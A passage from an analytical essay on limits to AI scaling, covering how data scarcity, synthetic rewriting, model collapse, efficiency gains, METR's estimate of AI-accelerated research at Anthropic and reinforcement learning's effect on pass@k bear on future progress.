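These results broadly support Epoch AI's allowance for repetition, but repetition wouldn't delay a data shortage for long. If four passes over a dataset are equivalent to having 3.7 times the data, they support about 14 times as much compute under the square-root rule. Training compute growing fivefold a year would increase by that much in less than two years.

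Better training methods could get more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and discourages overfitting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.2 times less data than the standard method to perform as well. Running several models for every token would take a lot of compute, but they distilled eight into one and kept 83% of the benefit. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. But Kim's main experiments used 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek's training run was 165,000 times larger, so the gain for frontier models could be quite different.

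### More passes or poorer text

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it or accept worse text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained its model, Loopie, on four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens because the team's earlier work had favoured this over one pass through a larger, poorer corpus. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German models, repeating a small set of dense text worked better than training on fresh random text, even well beyond four passes.

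Mohri and colleagues found that models with enough compute do better without data filtering. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped if the model was large enough and trained for long enough. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

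Differences in compute probably explain much of the disagreement. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on text selected by one common filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 1,000 times the compute for GPT-6 Astra. Below that level, repeating good text is usually better. But if their projection is right, the usable share of web text, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 40%, will rise as training runs grow.

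### Rewriting existing text

A language model can also restate each document in a new form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens made this way. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewriting is worthwhile when the compute it uses counts against the training budget. Rewriting takes about four FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and produces 32% of the training tokens, rewriting adds 21% to the training compute.

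On general web text, the best share of rewritten text in the training data was 32% at a budget of 10²² FLOP. On mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100%. The model trained with 32% rewritten text predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that did the rewriting, with about a tenth of its training compute. A model can therefore surpass its rewriter, though this one stayed behind on some kinds of text, including code. The rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the web text it rewrote contained, so part of the benefit was probably knowledge passed from the rewriter to the new model.

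A second experiment removed most of that advantage. The rewriter was the same size as the new model and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus a small set of example rewrites from a stronger model. Adding its rewrites to the training data still beat the best result from repeating the original text, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The rewrites contained almost no new information, so they probably helped by varying the wording, which makes it harder for the model to overfit to it.

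*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also found that training on text generated from a limited set of real documents worked better than repeating those documents. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, and generating the text took 19% to 27% of the total cost. However, Roberts and colleagues saw smaller gains when they started from a stronger set of documents, and they cite an earlier study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

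### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is model collapse. If each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, unusual material gradually disappears and the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Suppose the online shop trains a model on its customers' complaints, uses it to write new complaints, and trains the next model only on those. Complaints about late parcels will survive, but the process will probably lose a rare one, such as a complaint from a customer whose house stands on a national border and who was charged twice for delivery.

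The usual reply is that developers can keep the originals. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the data more diverse, reduced the problem. Rewriting also starts from a real document each time, so the strange complaint stays in the collection. This is a good answer for text that developers generate themselves and can label. But Roberts and colleagues tested only one generation of rewriting, so their results don't show what happens after five.

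Web text is harder to protect because the AI output in it is unlabelled. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages to lower the risk of model collapse. Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023, so their case for unfiltered text may not apply to a web with much more AI writing.

### Images, private text and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, together about three times the text on the indexed web. Even if all these tokens were as useful as text tokens, training datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up this extra supply in less than two years.

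Text and images probably aren't equally useful for training an agent that works with text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that after joint pretraining on both, fine-tuning on text alone was enough to bring out the model's visual reasoning and tool use. That is transfer from text to images, but a developer short of text needs transfer from images to text. Villalobos and colleagues mention some evidence that training on an even mix of two kinds of data can help with both.

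Social media and messaging apps might each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the shortage of training data by about a year and a half, but doing so would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. The text also belongs to rival companies that are unlikely to pool it. Licensing data on a smaller scale is more realistic. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it.

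Paying people to write a whole pretraining corpus would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Commissioned text makes more sense for teaching a model particular jobs, which may take only a small amount of suitable material. At the same unrealistic pace, 1,000 people would write about 9 billion tokens a year, more than the 6.5 billion tokens of recorded agent sessions in NVIDIA's mid-training mixture.

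### Records of agents' own work

Agents produce a lot of text as they work. During four weeks of reinforcement learning, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If the average attempt took 20,000 tokens, the attempts would total 2 trillion tokens, or about 8% of the amount used to pretrain the model.

Records of agent sessions can contain information the model didn't already have. When an agent changes a line of code and a test fails, the failure comes from the program, not from the model's guess about it. Developers can also keep only the sessions that succeeded.

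Several developers already train base models on records of agents' work. The developer of A.X K2 substantially raised the share of tool-use records and software-engineering data in pretraining, and DeepSeek added agent data during mid-training. Nemotron's gains from mid-training suggest that agents' records help prepare a model for agent work. But such records were only a small part of NVIDIA's data mixture, so the gains are little evidence of whether trillions of tokens of them could replace ordinary text. Millions of attempts at similar tasks may also be much less varied than the same amount of writing by different people.

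### Which fields can supply themselves

Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data most promising where outputs are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games. A developer could put thousands of errors like the shop's delivery bug into real programs, let agents repair them, and keep the sessions that pass the tests. Each round produces more training data, and a better agent can repair harder bugs.

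When an agent searches company filings, software can check whether it copied the right revenue figure, but not whether its explanation for a fall in profits is sensible. In customer service, a model can generate any number of complaints and refund decisions, but no test suite checks whether the decisions are fair or the complaints resemble those of real customers. A shop would have to learn this from its own customers, and most customer service records are private.

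New facts also have to come from outside the existing text, because rewriting can't supply them. Smaller languages have a similar problem, because they have less text and developers run out of it sooner.

Developers can keep all the text they already have, so none of this removes a base model's knowledge of other subjects. But if new data comes mainly from fields where answers can be checked automatically, those fields will make up a growing share of training. It is uncertain how much an agent that handles refunds would gain from more code and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic both measured loss on code, so their losses could keep falling even if a shortage of other text had stopped progress in other fields.

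## How much architecture and better recipes have raised efficiency

A developer that runs short of chips or text can try to get more out of what it has by improving its training recipe, as OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have done in 2026. But recipes might not keep improving if training runs stopped growing, because some improvements help only in large runs.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an improvement in a recipe by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase compute under the old recipe to match the new one. If the old recipe needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²², the gain is four. The developer can now reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, or use the old amount of compute to train a better model.

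*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute, *f(C)*. A model trained with the new recipe on *C/f(C)* FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old recipe on *C*. In the example, f(8 × 10²²) is 4, but f(8 × 10²⁵) could be 2 or 40, because a change may not help small and large runs equally.

The measure counts arithmetic operations, so it misses changes that make each operation cheaper or reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data from memory.

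### Using part of the model at a time

In a "dense" language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the network's large blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, for example, has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token. The table shows how much compute this saves compared with two hypothetical dense models, assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token.

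| | Dense, 120 billion | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Dense, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 120 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Compute for a trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 240 GB | 240 GB | 24 GB |

Compute-equivalent gain compares a model's training compute with that of a dense model that reaches the same loss. Nemotron takes a tenth of the compute of a dense model that uses all 120 billion parameters on every token, but that dense model would probably predict better, so Nemotron's gain is probably less than ten. If a dense model needed 24 billion parameters to match Nemotron's loss after training on the same text, it would take twice the compute. That would be a gain of two, which is the figure Gundlach and colleagues take from earlier research.

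The design needs a lot of memory because the chips have to hold all 120 billion parameters. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) describes this as a good tradeoff, because on today's graphics chips storage is less of a constraint than arithmetic, and arithmetic is less of a constraint than moving data. It puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixture-of-experts models at about 10 trillion.

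### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of the network that lets each token use information from the tokens before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-token bug report takes about half a million comparisons, while a million-token code repository takes about 500 billion.

Sparse attention reduces this computation. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention processes only those with the highest scores. If it compares each token with 2,000 others, the repository requires about 2 billion full comparisons. The indexer must still score every earlier token, so computation still grows with the square of the length, but the total is much lower.

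Generating text has a separate bottleneck, because the model must read stored data about all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, and chips fetch data much more slowly than they calculate. Grouped-query attention lets several of the model's attention heads, which run in parallel, share one set of stored data. If 64 heads share eight sets, the model has an eighth as much to read. Designs of this kind extended contexts from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands.

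State-space layers go further and keep only a fixed-size summary of everything so far. The compute they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary has to drop details as the text gets longer, so developers alternate these layers with ordinary attention layers.

These savings matter more for agents than for most chatbots, because an agent may read dozens of files and test logs before it changes a line of code. The savings would barely show up in a comparison of losses on short texts.

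### Optimizers and low precision

Adam, the usual optimizer for years, sets a separate step size for every parameter. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. If the raw change would strengthen one pattern in the matrix 100 times more than another, Muon rescales the change to strengthen both about equally. That may help the model learn rarer patterns sooner. The rescaling takes some extra arithmetic, which is worthwhile if training then needs fewer steps. Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2.

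Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits, so chips can process more of them per second and move them with less memory traffic. The number of operations stays the same, but an H100 does about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding. In one common 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.01 to 1 changes nothing. Thousands of small adjustments could be lost this way, so developers usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters.

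Magic says it had to build low-precision training that matches the quality of 32-bit arithmetic, among other foundations, before its larger runs worked. If this halved the cost per operation, Magic could buy twice as many operations with the same budget, but the compute-equivalent gain would still be one because reaching a given quality would take just as many operations.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

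In a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times per year. Training compute grew about 10 million times over roughly the same period. By these figures, efficiency accounted for more than a third of the combined growth in compute and efficiency on a logarithmic scale.

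An estimate like this compares models that differ in many ways at once. To separate the gains, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on small transformers, the standard design since 2017. They removed or replaced one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They found that newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order helped little, and that the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, and the choice of optimizer each helped more, but by less than a factor of two.

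The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline, an older kind of network. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies the gains from a list of papers. The group estimated that improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as mixture of experts, added less than another factor of ten, which leaves the total gain at small scale below 100.

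Most of the missing efficiency gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary forward, to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high loss, which small runs can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Based on their fitted curves, it would be about 77 times as efficient at the amounts of compute people used in 2017, close to the factor of 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the change.

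*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* suggests why the gap widens. An LSTM's summary of earlier text can hold only a limited amount, and the signals that adjust its parameters fade as they travel back through a long text. Both problems limit larger models, but a small model may not learn enough for either to matter much.

The other change of this kind is the move from OpenAI's original balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to 2023 and combined the results.

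| Source of the gain, 2023 compute | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with OpenAI's balance | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times that total. Some of the gap may be due to an overestimate, since one critic cited in the study argues that Ho's figure is about ten times too high.

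The extrapolation is a long one, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 frontier model. But the study's finding that the rate of progress depends on the starting point doesn't rely on the exact numbers. A developer that keeps the same transformer recipe and buys more chips will see its advantage over an LSTM grow every year, although the recipe hasn't improved. So the historical 2.5-fold annual gain is a poor forecast of what new ideas will bring, especially since developers have already switched to transformers and can't make that switch again.

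### Better data and better models

The experiments with LSTMs provided little evidence about the gains from better data, for which Gundlach and colleagues found only a very uncertain estimate of at most threefold. Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection in which a trained classifier selects the text.

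At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching to the newer model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. A better recipe helped about as much with old data as with new, so the two gains multiply to a combined 44-fold gain, or a little under twofold a year.

The small gain from model changes agrees with the ablations. Both studies find that changes to the transformer have reduced the compute needed for small runs only a few-fold. The large gain from data is harder to carry over to frontier models.

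Under the Chinchilla rule, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP calls for a model with about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText is big enough for that, so the experiment mainly compares text quality. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, in line with Mohri and colleagues' results on filtering. The experiment also tested models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Developers of newer datasets tune their filters by checking whether the selected text improves models, so the data may be better suited to such benchmarks than to long software tasks.

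On the other hand, a frontier run couldn't use the 2019 data, because a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need more than 6,000 passes over OpenWebText under the Chinchilla rule. For such a run, the most important improvement in data since 2019 may be that there is more of it, which makes the limited stock of text a concern for efficiency as well.

### What Magic measured

In September 2026, Magic used its own recipe to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of around $500,000. Magic estimates that matching its own largest model, which cost about $4 million, would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

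The measure is bits per byte, which is the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. It removes the effect of different tokenizers. Magic tested the models on its own codebase, codebases it had acquired from startups, recent research papers, and step-by-step solutions to private math problems. It removed documents that overlapped with its training data. On the private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202, enough to compress a 1,000-byte file to about 25 bytes. The table shows how many times less compute Magic's recipe needs to match each open model.

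| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Solutions to math problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The multiplier in the last row varies widely with the text. Within research papers, Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold for computer science but 21-fold for mathematics. Magic wants to automate AI research and chooses its data accordingly, so better-targeted text probably explains part of the gain. The company credits tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, taken together.

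Another part of the fiftyfold gap may come from DeepSeek wanting a model that is cheap to run. Magic's figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro took roughly 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With 33 trillion tokens, that means about 40 billion active parameters and more than 800 tokens per active parameter, which is heavy overtraining by the Chinchilla rule. The refitted formula, which describes dense models, suggests that a run at the most compute-efficient ratio of tokens to parameters would have reached the same loss with about 3.5 times less compute. If Magic trained closer to that ratio, the difference explains part of the gap.

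DeepSeek's recipe isn't the best one known either. Magic notes that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark improved on Kimi K2's efficiency by factors of 2.5 and 3.3. Dividing the Kimi K2 column by those factors leaves Magic with a 9- to 23-fold advantage over those two models. That fits its headline figure of more than tenfold, which is still a very large gain for one company. Outsiders can't make the same comparison with the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

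More compute still helped Magic, but by less each time. Magic reports losses on private code for four runs labelled e21 to e24, apparently after their compute in FLOP. The losses were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194, so the last step brought less than half the improvement of the one before. A single run may fall short for many reasons, but a developer with an efficient recipe evidently still faces diminishing returns.

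### When a gain needs a large run

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how measured efficiency gains can depend on scale. Mixture of experts might save only about 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of 1.1×, but provide a 4× gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that discovered the design at the smaller scale and then scaled up to the larger one would record a fourfold efficiency gain, but it would have recorded almost no gain if its compute had stayed fixed.

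If most efficiency gains are like this, better recipes can't replace growth in compute. Limits on chips, power and money would slow both compute growth and the efficiency gains that depend on it.

The size of this effect depends on how companies measure their progress. Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous recipe. Suppose a 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The measured gain is then a factor of 3.3. To exclude the contribution of extra compute, the company could use the 2026 recipe to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5.

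The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas Gundlach's factor of 352 builds up over many orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson concludes that scale dependence probably inflates companies' own estimates only slightly. But the figures in this example are also made up, and no one can check the conclusion until the companies publish the real ones.

Patel and Han's results provide some support. They found a 44-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the gain didn't depend on large runs. But much of it came from data, and that part is the most likely to shrink in a bigger model.

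Patel and Han, however, think the main value of better architecture has always been to make more compute usable, rather than to save compute. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* gives the example of QK norm, a simple method that rescales the quantities used to compute attention scores. Without it, the scores in a big model can grow so large during training that they overflow the range of low-precision numbers and ruin the run. QK norm hardly changes the loss of a small model, so an ablation would measure an efficiency gain of about 1x, or almost no improvement, but a developer of a large model may not be able to finish training without it.

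Optimizers may be a similar case. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that large-scale training became possible only with Adam, because simpler methods failed. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over one simpler method, stochastic gradient descent, stayed about the same as models grew. Both could be right, since a method can work acceptably at 29 million parameters and fail at 29 billion.

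This reply is a convincing account of past progress, and it means that a small gain in an ablation is weak evidence that architecture research will yield little more. But it also makes efficiency even less of a substitute for chips, because an invention that allows a training run ten times larger is of little use to a developer that can't pay for the run.

Finding new improvements also takes compute. Magic saw many ideas improve tiny models but not big ones, so a developer has to test promising changes on models of a reasonable size before trusting them.

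### AI systems that improve the recipe

Much of this work suits AI agents. An agent can propose a new filter for web text, train small models with and without it, and compare the scores. According to Patel and Han, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could have found through such trials.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much agents already contribute. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

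Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

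METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI assistance alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible for details of a training recipe, but the redactions leave outsiders with only METR's judgment and one index.

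If METR is right, recipes must be improving much more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as depending on effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better recipes). If training compute and recipe gains each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and making two years' progress in one would require it to grow 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, recipes must improve 27-fold in that year, which used to take three years. Under somewhat different assumptions, Cotra finds that recipes would be improving at 2.5 to 3 times their old pace.

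Researchers would need an even larger boost, because they also depend on compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives labor and experiments equal weight, research output grows three times as fast only with nine times the labor. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times the labor, because the easy discoveries come first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times. The two figures are at least compatible, though the model is crude and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

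Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this finding as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labor barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The finding doesn't test the milder view that compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace, or show how many improvements need ever larger runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

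### Whether reinforcement learning arrived late

Some or all of the same acceleration may instead be a single jump at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit such a jump with no change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. In that case, the acceleration is real but smaller, and a larger model family supplied part of the gain.

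Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, raises a stronger challenge in a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at the frontier had sped up once before, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed nothing similar in 2024 and then roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the simplest explanation could be that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI.

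This explanation has the advantage of needing only one cause for two similar events. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, when agents were much weaker. The explanation also fits METR's view that something other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. However, METR's team saw Anthropic's internal figures on RL and compute use, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

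Anthropic's base-model losses provide a partial check on RL's role, because RL can't lower them. These losses may also have fallen faster in 2026, though the rate less than doubled and the evidence comes mainly from unreleased models. This suggests that RL doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic sped up because it started RL late, it should stay at its new pace, and OpenAI should not speed up a second time. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and it should also rise at other developers that use them. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubled pace is mostly evidence of how much RL can add to a base model, and is little evidence of how fast the recipe for the base model is improving.

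## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Large-scale RL has made agents much better, but researchers disagree about what it changes. It might bring out abilities that the base model already has but rarely uses, in which case further RL will eventually stop helping and developers will need a better base model. Or it might create new abilities, in which case agents could keep improving even if pretraining stalled.

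### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that fixes a bug in 5% of attempts (pass@1) has a 40% chance of fixing it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) and a 99.4% chance in 100 (pass@100). If RL raised the success rate per attempt to 60%, the agent would be far more useful, but the base model could already fix the bug.

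A base model can solve more tasks than its RL-trained version when both get many attempts at each task. For example, out of 100 bugs, a base model might have a 20% chance per attempt of fixing each of 60, a 1% chance for each of another 30, and no chance for the last 10. After RL, it might have an 80% chance for each of the 60 easier bugs and no chance for the others. With enough attempts, the base model would fix 90 bugs and the RL-trained version would fix 60.

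| Attempts per bug | Bugs the base model fixes | Bugs the RL-trained model fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 56 | 60 |
| 100 | 79 | 60 |

RL can have this effect because it makes rewarded attempts more probable and all others less probable. If the model finds a working repair only once in 100 attempts, that repair may never turn up during training, in which case RL won't reinforce it and may make it even rarer.

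*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, which suggests that RL had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

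At large values of *k*, a model might get some answers right by lucky guessing. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing a test suite.

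*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from RL, describes a milder case in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

This loss matters less to a company using an agent than to the agent's developer. The online shop wants the first repair to work. To benefit from a high pass@100, it would have to pay for 100 attempts and then find a good one. Its test suite could identify a working fix for the delivery bug, but not a correct refund decision. The developer is affected more because later rounds of RL have fewer kinds of success to build on.

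### Longer training and harder tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and relied too heavily on mathematics, which the models already knew well. In *ProRL*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the logic puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt.

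ProRL found that the gains in pass@k were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the model was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve. ProRL started from a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's examples, so we can't tell from its results how much RL would add to a pure base model.

*KARL* (2026) found large gains for agents that search for information. After three rounds of RL, the agent's score with one attempt matched the original model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the original's best of 16. *KARL* interprets this as RL expanding what the model can do. But 16 attempts is few by the standards of Yue and colleagues. In the invented example above, the base model is still behind after 10 attempts and well ahead after 100. *KARL*'s result is good evidence that RL improves the agent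 at budgets a customer might pay for, but much weaker evidence about what the original model could do with hundreds of attempts.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, each limited to a fixed number of rounds of interaction with its tools. By this definition, RL expands the boundary if the trained agent can solve even one problem outside the original set. If the agent only solves the same problems more often, RL has improved its efficiency.

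These definitions are clear, but nobody can run unlimited attempts. A more basic problem is that a language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any solution that fits within the limits by chance. Taken literally, the definitions then put almost everything inside the base model's boundary and leave RL nothing to add. Any practical claim about new abilities therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

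### New skills from familiar steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build a complex skill by making its simple steps more reliable. In the earlier example of 20 correct choices in a row, a model that gets each choice right half the time would almost certainly fail a pass@256 test. If practice on shorter tasks raised its accuracy to 90% per choice, it would succeed about once in eight attempts. By the usual test, RL would have created a new ability, although the model could already make each choice correctly half the time.

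This removes much of the apparent conflict between the studies. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes checking, before RL, whether a base model can do the individual steps and whether it produces complete solutions often enough for RL to find them. If it does, RL mainly makes those solutions more common, as Yue and colleagues found. If it can do the steps but rarely combines them, the right training can produce solutions that look new. A model that can't do one of the steps has to learn it some other way.

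*Primitives and Paths* found that, on artificial tasks, RL that rewarded only the final answer improved only those copies of the model that already reached some correct solutions. Knowing all the steps wasn't enough, but when the researchers first taught the model to combine them, it began to produce complete solutions, and RL then led to large gains.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on artificial reasoning problems and controlled all three stages of training, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL raised pass@128 only on problems somewhat harder than those in pretraining. On easier problems it made the model more reliable but did not let it solve more of them, and on much harder problems it had nothing to reinforce. RL could build on pretraining in an unfamiliar setting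 if about 1% of the pretraining data covered that setting, but not if almost none did. Splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL worked better than using it all for RL.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that RL can help create abilities, but gives much of the credit to whatever lets the model make attempts it couldn't make before, such as search or interaction with an environment. A coding agent interacts with its environment by running tests, whereas the models in the early mathematics experiments had only their own reasoning.

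### How far more RL can go

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance depends on the amount of RL. The success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve in the compute, *C*:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here *R₀* is the success rate before RL, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and *B* is 1, it reaches 40% when *C* equals *M*, 56.4% with ten times as much compute, and 59.6% with 100 times as much.

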